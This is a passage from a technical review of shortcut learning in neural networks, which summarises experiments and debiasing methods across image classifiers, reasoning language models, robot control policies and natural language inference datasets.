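They tested the idea on Waterbirds and two other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and gender is the shortcut. In CivilComments, it is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the researchers chose the training settings without any group labels:

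| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| **Just Train Twice** | 71.7% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| **Penalty on squared scores** | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

These are averages of only two runs, but all four margin-control losses beat ERM on all three datasets. When the researchers used group labels to choose the settings, ERM's score on CelebA rose to 72.8% and the penalty's to 81.4%. ERM's score on CelebA varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay (which pushes weights towards zero). The researchers suggest that large values of both stop the margins from growing, as margin control does.

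Margin control still needs some counterexamples. In the case where the shortcut always matched the label, the weights (0.1, 0.3) already gave every example the same margin, so the penalty would leave their ratio unchanged. If a model has more parameters than there are training examples, many solutions can equalise the margins, including some that memorise the training data.

### Predictivity and availability

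"Magnitude" is easy to define for a list of numbers but harder to define for a photograph. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader idea, *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. The paper distinguishes this from *predictivity*, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label.

To vary the two separately, they generated data from a core feature and a shortcut, each a single number, and mixed them into inputs of 100 numbers. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time. They made the shortcut more available by scaling it up before mixing. After training, they queried the model on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and measured how closely its answers followed the shortcut rather than the core feature. They call this quantity reliance, and they subtracted the reliance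 of the best possible classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

The subtraction matters because the optimal classifier also used the shortcut. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time, for example, the optimal classifier weighted the core feature about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut. Neural networks deviated from this weighting, and when the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. Adding layers increased the bias when the shortcut was scaled to 64 times the core feature.

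Nonlinearity also increased the bias. A network's *activation function* is the operation that each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The most common one, ReLU, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias. Hermann and colleagues derived that very wide two-layer ReLU networks are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and distance between the class averages. The derivation assumes tightly clustered classes and approximates the network's behaviour.

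This may seem to contradict the result of Puli and colleagues, whose linear model was badly biased. The likely explanation is that the classes in the data of Hermann and colleagues overlap, so no linear model can classify everything correctly. Cross-entropy then has a definite optimum, and tripling a feature's scale cuts its best weight to a third. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, there is no such optimum, and the tendency of training to favour small weights determines which features the model relies on.

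Size in the image seems to be one form of availability. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label. The network favoured the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive than the smaller shape's. In a version of Waterbirds where the bird matched the label 99% of the time, the network was also much more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

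### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Neural networks tend to fit their data with simple functions, which is called *simplicity bias*. Shah and colleagues proved in 2020 that in one setting a network learns a linear rule before a nonlinear one during its first pass through the data. Hermann and Lampinen found in the same year that networks can rely on a feature linearly related to the label over a more predictive one related nonlinearly. This bias would favour many shortcuts because, for example, an image's overall colour is simpler to compute than the shape of a bird.

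Simplicity bias explains why a network learns the shortcut first but, as Puli and colleagues point out, not why it fails to switch to a better feature later. One explanation is *gradient starvation*, which Pezeshki and colleagues described in 2021. With cross-entropy, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut has given most examples a margin of 5, they have about one seventy-fifth of their original influence, so they do little to help the network learn the core feature that they also contain. Examples where the shortcut fails keep their influence for longer, but there are few of them and the network can memorise them.

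Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured this on CivilComments. In an ordinary classifier, the gradient from the majority examples vanished quickly, while that from the minority examples started high and then decayed. The theory is less certain than this observation. Puli and colleagues show that in their linear problem, a key assumption of Pezeshki's proof fails, even though the penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from it works there.

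If simplicity bias is partly a product of a network's design, changing the design should change which feature the network relies on. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with collages that joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10, which covers ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Both halves predicted the label in training, but only the digit did in one test set and only the photograph in the other. A small ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy on the photograph test was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

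The researchers then learned new activation functions, each represented as a curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on validation collages in which only the chosen half, either the photograph or the digit, predicted the label. The learned curve made the network rely more on whichever half had been chosen.

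The preference for digits only partly reversed. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs without a competing cue, and with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. The method also needs validation data in which the shortcut fails, so someone must already know what the shortcut is. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the preference depends on the architecture and isn't inevitable under gradient descent. Teney and colleagues also found that ReLU is close to the best choice for ordinary image classification, so replacing it everywhere would probably do little good.

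### Batch size as a possible influence

Training usually computes each update from a small random batch of examples. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that this randomness works against shortcuts. They assume a network has one group of units for the core feature and a separate group for the shortcut. They model each training example as a player in a game with two strategies, which are to update mainly the core group or mainly the shortcut group. The payoff is how much the example's own loss falls, and strategies with higher payoffs spread.

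An example gains most from an update when other examples in it push in the same direction. If the network learns the shortcut first, an update computed from the whole dataset mostly follows the shortcut. The few examples that push toward the core feature then gain little, and under the paper's assumptions their strategy dies out and the shortcut strategy takes over. Small random batches sometimes contain mostly core-pushing examples, which then gain enough for their strategy to spread and, under the same assumptions, take over.

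The researchers tested this on a version of Colored MNIST in which the digit determines the label and the colour matches it 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation in the raw images and the digit category for 16.6%, which fits with networks learning colour first. After training on the full dataset at once, the examples' gradients still separated by colour, whereas with batches of 128 they separated by digit. Smaller batches also reduced the measured shortcut bias, while adding noise to the images increased it. Test accuracy was 97.10% with the full dataset and 98.06% with small batches, but these tests were in-distribution, so the figures are weak evidence of how much the networks relied on colour.

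The theory also assumes squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy, and only one shortcut. Developers routinely train with small batches, and their models still learn shortcuts, so any protection this gives must be limited.

### Language models rewarded for their final answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, apply a similar argument to language models that learn reasoning from rewards. *Outcome supervision* rewards only a correct final answer, while *process supervision* rewards each correct step. They assume that in training, the core reasoning adds no information about the reward once the shortcut is known, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Under these assumptions, the model can earn the full reward from an internal representation that contains nothing about the reasoning beyond what the shortcut reveals.

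They derive a lower bound on the error of such a model outside the training distribution:

out-of-distribution error ≥ (1 − η)·δ

Here η is the share of possible problem types on which the shortcut gives the right answer, and δ is the minimum average loss on the rest. The bound does not depend on the number of training examples, so more problems of the same types would not help. The bound holds for a model that uses only the shortcut, but the claim that training produces such a model comes mostly from the assumptions. If the reasoning predicts the reward on even a few training problems where the shortcut fails, the first assumption no longer holds exactly.

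For their experiment, the researchers took 472 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and rewrote them with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. The shortcut was to apply the usual rules anyway. They compared three small open models under the two kinds of supervision:

| Model and supervision | Usual rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B, outcome** | 68.0% | 38.1% |
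| **Qwen2.5-3B, process** | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, outcome** | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, process** | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| **Llama-3-8B, outcome** | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| **Llama-3-8B, process** | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Process supervision made little difference under the usual rules but a large one under the altered rules. Models trained on outcomes often restated the new rule correctly, then calculated with the old one. The habit of using the standard order of operations came from pre-training on ordinary text, so the result supports process supervision more than it supports the theory. It shows only that outcome rewards did less to overcome the shortcut, not that they created it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for much larger models.

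### Classifiers that model the whole input

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, and can stop learning once a few features let it predict labels confidently. A *generative classifier* learns p(x | y), the probability of the input given each label, and picks the label that makes p(x | y)·p(y) largest. Because it has to model the whole input, a shortcut alone can't satisfy its training objective.

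Li, Kumar and Pathak built such classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify a new image, they added noise to it, had the model remove the noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model with the label at the start of each passage and chose the label that made the passage most probable.

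They compared these with ordinary classifiers on five benchmarks. Besides the three datasets described above, they used Camelyon, which consists of tissue slides with a new hospital in the test, and FMoW, which consists of satellite images from new periods and several regions. The "shifted" columns give accuracy on the worst group, on the new hospital, or on the worst region in the new period:

| | ERM, in-distribution | Generative, in-distribution | ERM, shifted | Generative, shifted |
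|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| **CelebA** | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| **Camelyon** | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| **FMoW** | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| **CivilComments** | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The researchers trained every model from scratch and chose settings without using group labels. Their ERM score on Waterbirds is far below the 69.1% that Puli and colleagues obtained, so the gains in the two papers aren't directly comparable. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier with balanced classes reached 68.9%, almost as high as the generative classifier's score.

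Two further tests make it more likely that the objective caused the improvement. Making ordinary image classifiers larger did not improve their performance on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, a generative classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%. The same architecture reached only 35.4% when trained to predict both the text and its label, about the same as the 35.7% from predicting the label alone. The generative classifier's gradients also stayed similar in size for majority and minority examples throughout training, so it kept learning from the majority examples.

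Generative classifiers have drawbacks. Classifying an image with a diffusion model takes many passes through the network for each label, which the researchers say requires too much computation to be practical. On CivilComments, in-distribution accuracy fell by almost 11 points. The method also depends on the core feature varying little within each class. In an artificial problem that met this condition, a simple generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, whereas logistic regression, its ordinary counterpart, needed thousands. When the researchers made the core feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution.

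### Reliance from the data and reliance from the learner

The subtraction that Hermann and colleagues use gives a way to divide up the blame:

model's reliance = reliance of the optimal classifier + excess reliance from the learner

In the earlier example with two imperfect cues, even the optimal classifier follows the shortcut whenever the cues disagree. In the linear experiment of Puli and colleagues, the optimal classifier ignores the shortcut, so all of the model's reliance on it is excess. Waterbirds is close to the linear experiment because the bird determines the label. The data still contribute, though, because the learner's preference for the background does damage only when the background usually matches the bird. In hospital X-rays, the visible signs of disease may leave the diagnosis in doubt, so the optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut and the excess are probably both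 substantial, but none of these experiments measures them.

Changing the learner can reduce shortcut use only to the level of the optimal classifier. A perfect generative classifier, for instance, would recover the training distribution's exact probabilities through Bayes' rule, so it would use an informative shortcut just as the optimal classifier does. Margin control assumes that the core feature determines the label, and Puli and colleagues leave ambiguous labels to future work.

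Some changes to the data also affect only one of the two terms. Giving extra weight to rare groups can make the shortcut uninformative, which changes the optimal classifier. But if the model can fit every training example, the maximum-margin solution stays the same, because it requires a margin of at least 1 from each example, whatever its weight in the loss. With enough training, the reweighted model therefore reaches the same solution as the unweighted one. Discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size does change the solution, but the smaller dataset is easier to memorise.

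Removing the suspected shortcut from the inputs, where possible, gives a designer a rough idea of which term matters more. If accuracy on new in-distribution data barely falls, the core feature was probably sufficient, and a different loss or architecture might work. In the original Colored MNIST, however, colour carried information that the digit lacked. Removing it lowered training accuracy by about 14 points, and no improvement to the learner could close that gap.

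## Experiments with several shortcuts in images and robot control

Waterbirds and most other debiasing benchmarks contain one deliberate shortcut, so they can't show how a model's use of a second shortcut changes when a designer deals with the first. To test this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset with two shortcuts (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2022).

### Cars with two shortcuts

The dataset, UrbanCars, consists of composite images. Each has a car in the centre, a scene behind it and another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country ones, such as trucks and vans. An urban car usually appears in a place like an alley, next to something like a stop sign. A country car usually appears on something like a forest road, next to an animal such as a cow. In training, the background matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object,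 independently of the background. *GRIT* (2025), a later paper that uses UrbanCars, gives these counts of training images for each type of car:

| | Object matches | Object doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| **Background matches** | 3,610 | 190 |
| **Background doesn't match** | 190 | 10 |

Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the rarest group, in which both shortcuts mislead, so Li and colleagues added three measures. Each is in-distribution accuracy minus accuracy on one set of images. The background gap uses images where only the background misleads, the object gap uses images where only the object misleads, and the combined gap uses images where both do.

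With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 reached 97.6% accuracy in distribution. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points to 82% when only the background was misleading (the background gap), by 11.2 points to 86% when only the object was (the object gap), and by 69.2 points to 28% when both were (the combined gap). The model used both shortcuts, and when only one was misleading, the other usually kept the answer right.

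### Correcting one shortcut at a time

Li and colleagues then tried methods that use labels for the shortcuts. The simplest is subsampling, which discards images until every group is the same size. GroupDRO keeps all the images and aims to minimise the loss of the worst group. It gives each group a weight. After each batch, it multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss, rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and updates the model on the weighted loss. Last-layer retraining starts from a normally trained network, freezes every layer except the last, and refits the last layer on data with balanced groups. It can work only if the frozen layers already represent the core feature.

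The table shows the results when these methods had labels for only one of the two shortcuts. ERM used the labels only to decide when to stop training. A negative gap means the model did better on that group than in distribution.

| Method and labelled shortcut | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM, background** | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
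| **Subsampling, background** | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| **GroupDRO, background** | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| **Last-layer retraining, background** | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| **ERM, object** | 97.6% | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| **Subsampling, object** | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| **GroupDRO, object** | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| **Last-layer retraining, object** | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

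Every method narrowed the gap for the labelled shortcut and widened the gap for the other one. Balancing the groups by object caused the largest change, widening the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points. The model was then right on only 33% of images with a misleading background, which is worse than guessing.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) argues that a matching object used to help counteract a misleading background, and that balancing removes this help. The widening therefore doesn't require the model to put more weight on the background. Consistent with this account, accuracy after balancing by object was 33% when only the background was misleading and 31% when both shortcuts were, so the object now made almost no difference.

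Subsampling probably made the problem worse by shrinking the dataset. According to the counts in *GRIT*, balancing by one shortcut keeps only 800 of the 8,000 training images. Balancing by object cuts the number of images with a misleading background from 400 to about 40, leaving the model far fewer counterexamples to learn from. GroupDRO keeps every image, and its background gap widened to 31.4 points, compared with 60.2 with subsampling.

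The combined gap shrank in all six cases. When Li and colleagues subsampled by background, accuracy on images where both shortcuts misled rose from 29% to 57%. A designer who checked only that group would see a clear improvement and miss the drop in accuracy on images where only the object misled. A designer could also make the opposite mistake and reject a useful method because one gap grew slightly. One augmentation method cut the combined gap from 69.2 points to 19.4 and eliminated the object gap, while the background gap rose from 15.3 to 16.0. Li and colleagues count this as an example of the Whac-A-Mole effect, but most designers would surely accept that trade.

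Using labels for both shortcuts avoided the problem. GroupDRO had a background gap of 10.9 points, an object gap of 3.6 and a combined gap of 16.4, with 91.6% accuracy in distribution. Subsampling had smaller gaps, but its in-distribution accuracy fell to 71.1%. This drop is unsurprising because the smallest of the eight groups has 10 images, so equal groups would leave only 80 in total.

Alavi found the same pattern, with smaller effects, in a version of Waterbirds that adds a watermark as a second shortcut. The background matched the bird in 95% of training images and the watermark in 90%. Alavi "covered" a shortcut by randomising it in every training image, which keeps the dataset the same size:

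| Shortcuts covered | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| **Background** | — | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| **Watermark** | 86.2% | — | 85.8% |
| **Both** | — | — | 98.2% |

Covering either shortcut lowered scores by four to six points on the images where only the other shortcut was misleading, but raised the worst group's score by about 20 points or more.

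### Shortcuts that the network learns at different times

Labelling shortcuts takes a lot of work, so some methods infer the groups from the mistakes of an initial model. Just Train Twice trains this model for only a few epochs (passes through the data). If the initial model relies on the background, its mistakes will mostly be images with misleading backgrounds. Giving those images extra weight when training a second model then teaches it to rely less on the background.

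This works less well when a network learns its shortcuts one after another. Li and colleagues compared the ERM model's answers with the background and the object in a balanced set of images. After one epoch, the answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two epochs, they matched each about 71% of the time. The result of Just Train Twice depended on when the first stage stopped:

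| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| **Just Train Twice, one epoch first** | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| **Just Train Twice, two epochs first** | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

The one-epoch result makes sense because the initial model had mainly learned the background, so its mistakes revealed little about other cues. The two-epoch result is harder to explain, since by then the initial model relied on both cues about equally and its mistakes should have revealed both. Another method that infers groups from an initial model showed the same reversal, with an object gap of 24.7 points after one epoch and a background gap of 21.5 points after two.

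*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of how available a feature is to a network misses a shortcut that the network learns after another one.

Methods like Just Train Twice don't entirely avoid labels either. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) points out that researchers tune them on validation data with labelled shortcuts. Those labels can leave out some shortcuts. In an experiment with one known and one unknown shortcut, *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) found that methods that relied less on labels for the known shortcut were more robust to both.

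### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues studied shortcuts that nobody had planted in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters with the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. A ResNet-50 classified only 48% of those validation images correctly, compared with 76% of images overall.

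The researchers created the ImageNet-W test set by laying a transparent watermark over every validation image. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", because models responded to a watermark even when its text was new. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested and by 26.7 points for the ResNet-50.

Not all of that drop shows reliance on the shortcut. The ResNet-50's probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points on average, so some of the errors probably came from the overlay obscuring the picture. The result for images of cartons is more convincing, because the model's accuracy on them rose by 40 points even though the overlay should make a carton harder to recognise.

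Larger models with more training data lost less accuracy, but all lost some. CLIP, which learns from web images and captions, improved on cartons by 12 to 16 points when the watermark appeared, even without training on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web dataset used to train some versions of CLIP.

They also measured reliance on texture and background, to see whether reducing reliance on one of the three shortcuts increased reliance on another. The evidence for substitution is weaker here than on UrbanCars. After they retrained a model's last layer on images with altered textures, the watermark raised accuracy on the carton class by 36 points, up from 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this 6-point increase amounts to three images. Adding watermarks to the training images reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNet-W from 25.4 points to 5.8,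 while the background gap rose from 5.19 to 5.34. Many of the other increases they report are also only a few per cent of the original gap.

Some differences between pre-trained models were larger. One model trained on 3.6 billion images had a gap of 19.8 points on a texture test, compared with 50.4 for an ordinary model of the same architecture. But the first model had a larger background gap, 10.4 points compared with 5.4. The two models differ in much more than their use of texture, so the comparison doesn't show that reducing one shortcut caused the other to grow.

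### Editing several known shortcuts

Li and colleagues found that edits to counter the known shortcuts in training images can interfere with one another. Altering an image's texture, for instance, can leave its watermark more conspicuous. Their method, *Last Layer Ensemble*, keeps the edits apart. All images pass through one shared network, but each type of edit has its own final layer, and so do the unedited images. Another layer learns to recognise which edit an image resembles. At test time, its output determines how much weight each final layer gets.

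On UrbanCars, the edits swapped backgrounds and objects between urban and country cars. Last Layer Ensemble had a background gap of 2.1 points, an object gap of 2.7 and a combined gap of 5.9, with 96.7% accuracy in distribution. On ImageNet, it narrowed the gaps for all three shortcuts, although one texture gap fell only from 56.2 points to 54.9. Without the layer that recognises edits, the drop on ImageNet-W was 17.8 points instead of 6.2.

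The method doesn't need a shortcut label for each image, but someone must know how many shortcuts there are, what type each one is, and how to edit it. Alavi tried to automate the first part. The procedure compares images that are difficult for a model with ones it classifies confidently, uses other AI models to describe the differences, and tests whether editing the suspected cue changes the model's output. It identified both shortcuts in UrbanCars.

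Removing them was harder. Worst-group accuracy rose from ERM's 20.0% to 94.1% when the procedure could choose from ready-made edits for the benchmark, but only to 72.0% when an image generator had to make the edits. Across the datasets Alavi checked, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background to the other type.

Alavi also tested what happens when a designer knows only half of the shortcuts. The task was to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border. After the first four were covered, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where the only misleading shortcuts were among the other four. It dropped significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of these images and rose in none.

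### Methods that don't name the shortcuts

Two methods from 2025 try to reduce reliance on several shortcuts that haven't been identified in advance. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe that models relying on shortcuts are often overconfident, so in *MiMu* they train a first model with an extra penalty on confident mistakes. A second model then learns from the first one's outputs, while random masking hides parts of the image from its attention. The masking discourages the second model from depending on any one region.

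They tested MiMu on nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs, with watermarks added to the training images as a second shortcut. All the models in the table scored about 98% in distribution. The columns give accuracy when the background, the watermark or both came from a random class:

| | Random background | Random watermark | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 77.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
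| **Just Train Twice** | 77.3% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| **MiMu** | 80.2% | 80.4% | 78.7% |

MiMu improved all three scores, so there is no sign of substitution, but it still got about a fifth of the images wrong. Most of the gain came from the first model, which scored 79.5%, 80.7% and 77.9% on its own.

In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) look for shortcuts in a network's internal representation. They reason that if the network gives images from different classes the same answer, those images probably share features that it wrongly associates with that answer. The method searches for a small set of directions in the representation that capture these features, then retrains the last layer so that it classifies the images correctly but predicts the label poorly from those features alone. On chest X-rays where the patient's race and gender acted as shortcuts, worst-group accuracy rose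 from 22.0% with ERM to 75.0%.

In Alavi's tests on UrbanCars, ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 88.5% without shortcut labels, compared with 80.5% for GroupDRO, which used them. However, ShortcutProbe retrains the last layer on held-out validation data. The UrbanCars validation set has equal numbers of images in every group, so neither shortcut predicts the label there, which may account for much of the gain. On two versions of Spawrious, another benchmark with misleading backgrounds, ShortcutProbe did no better than ERM.

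### Traces of the camera

Unlike a watermark or a cow, some shortcuts are invisible to people, such as the traces that a camera model or JPEG compression leaves in an image's pixels. *Invisible Shortcuts* shows that vision models detect these traces and that doing so can help them fit their training data. On the web, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

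To test whether such correlations cause the sensitivity, the researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how often its images used that setting. The stronger the correlation, the better the trained networks could identify JPEG settings and the more those settings interfered with recognising objects. The networks also became better at detecting traces that the experiment had not linked to the classes, including resizing and the make of the camera.

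The researchers added a layer to existing models and trained it to hide the JPEG settings from a classifier built to detect them. The models became less sensitive to those settings and to other traces, and they recognised objects as well as before or slightly better. The researchers present this as contradicting Li and colleagues' finding that reducing one bias amplifies others.

These results may not actually conflict. JPEG compression, resizing and camera hardware all leave fine pixel patterns, so a change that suppresses one can easily suppress the rest, whereas a background and a cow have much less in common. The experiment also measured overall sensitivity to each trace, and didn't use flip groups in which one trace pointed to the wrong answer while another pointed to the right one. It does show that debiasing can help with untargeted shortcuts, at least when they resemble the targeted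 one.

### Where shortcuts sit in a network

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much of the damage from a shortcut lies in the last layer, the only layer that last-layer retraining changes. They trained a main network and a hybrid side by side. The main network learned either from data with a shortcut or from clean data, in which the shortcut was uninformative. The hybrid shared the main network's early layers throughout training, while its remaining layers learned from the other kind of data.

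In pre-trained networks with a shortcut that was nearly always right, training only the last layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors across three datasets and four architectures, which helps explain why last-layer retraining can work. In the reverse hybrid on Waterbirds, a last layer trained on the shortcut data did almost no harm when all the earlier layers came from the clean network. The earlier layers must make the shortcut easy to use before the last layer can rely on it.

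No single layer was responsible for the shortcuts, and the layers involved varied. The networks tended to encode a watermark in earlier layers than they encoded gender in photographs of celebrities. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods that treat layers differently need to suit the dataset and architecture.

Retraining only the last layer did not always work in Alavi's experiments. On the watermarked birds, which used a pre-trained network, editing the shortcuts and retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. On cats and dogs with four shortcuts, which used a network trained from scratch, last-layer retraining gave 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for full retraining. That network had apparently never learned to represent the animals well enough for a new last layer to use.

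### Shortcuts in robot training data

Models that control robots can learn shortcuts too. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. If each task in the training data has its own camera position or background, the model can learn to identify the task from those cues and ignore the instruction.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found this behaviour in models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations. In simulation, they told three models to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another part.

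They blame the way the collection was assembled. It combines many smaller datasets, each with little variety and little overlap with the others. To see why this matters, suppose that a collection has two equal parts with no tasks or viewpoints in common, and that within each part any task can occur with any viewpoint. Xing and colleagues measure the link between task and viewpoint on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other):

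strength of the link = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total entropy, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within the two parts, and it grows with their variety. If each part has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each part has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. As long as the parts don't overlap, the link never reaches 0, because the viewpoint always shows which part a demonstration came from.

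Variety can also hurt generalization. In one simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, but no two tasks shared a viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

Researchers fine-tuned a model called π0 to control a real robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the model succeeded only 20% of the time and often performed the wrong task. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success rose to 75%, and the robot stopped using the viewpoint to choose its task, even though the training data still showed each original task from only one viewpoint. Using an image generator to show each original task from the other viewpoint raised success from 20% to 55%.

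### Scrubbing visual cues from robot training

Because new demonstrations are expensive, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) changes the training instead. Its method, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the model's representation of the image. The classifier is trained to succeed, while the visual part of the model is trained to make it fail. As a result, visual signs of the task keep changing during training, and the instruction becomes the more reliable signal.

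They tested this in two simulators, LIBERO and RoboTwin, and on a real robot. In each case, two tasks came with different visual cues in training, and the test swapped the cues. The cue was the viewpoint in LIBERO, the background colour in RoboTwin, and the colour of a cup together with a towel in the background on the real robot. Each cell gives the result without scrubbing, then with it. "Followed the cue" is the share of swapped trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the cue instead of the one in the instruction.

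| Test and model | Success, cues swapped | Followed the cue | Success, cues as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LIBERO, SmolVLA** | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| **LIBERO, π0** | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| **LIBERO, π0.5** | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| **RoboTwin, π0** | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| **RoboTwin, π0.5** | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| **Real robot, SmolVLA** | 47.5% → 92.5% | 27.5% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |
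| **Real robot, SmolVLA-V1** | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

Scrubbing raised success with swapped cues in every case, and the results were generally good except for π0.5. On LIBERO, scrubbing worked in only two of π0.5's three training runs, and in both simulators π0.5 became much worse at the combinations it had trained on. The real-robot results are impressive but come from one training run per model and 20 trials per combination. The researchers chose the scrubbing strength partly by its success with swapped cues, so a developer would need some tests with swapped cues to tune the method.

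Whether a model took the shortcut depended on more than the data. Without scrubbing, SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint on LIBERO, while the larger π0 nearly always did. Gerigk and colleagues also replaced the vision-language model inside SmolVLA with Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark scores of the vision-language models they tried. The resulting robot model often followed the viewpoint and rarely succeeded.

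Adding a second cue made the shortcut much stronger. When only the cup's colour matched the task, SmolVLA-V1 succeeded in 57.5% of swapped trials and followed the cue in 17.5%. When the towel matched too, it never succeeded and always followed the cues. Scrubbing worked against both cues together, but the researchers don't report what happened when only one was misleading, so the experiment can't rule out that the model substitutes one cue for the other.

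Unlike balancing or editing a particular cue, task scrubbing doesn't require a developer to list the cups, towels and camera angles in advance, because its classifier looks for any visual sign of the task. Task scrubbing would not help if the robot identified the task in some other way, such as from the starting position of its arm.

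## Debiasing question answering and inference models

In most of the image experiments, researchers planted the shortcuts themselves. Language datasets contain many shortcuts that arose by accident. Researchers have documented several in the same dataset, so they can correct for one and measure what happens to the others.

### The cues in each task

Natural language inference models compare a *premise* with a *hypothesis*, and the right label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise. MultiNLI, a common training set, has about 393,000 pairs. Some of its shortcuts, such as negation words, are in the hypothesis alone. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained a model on the hypotheses alone, and it chose the right label 60.4% of the time. A classifier given only the lengths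 of the two sentences reached 41.3%, about six points better than always guessing the most common label.

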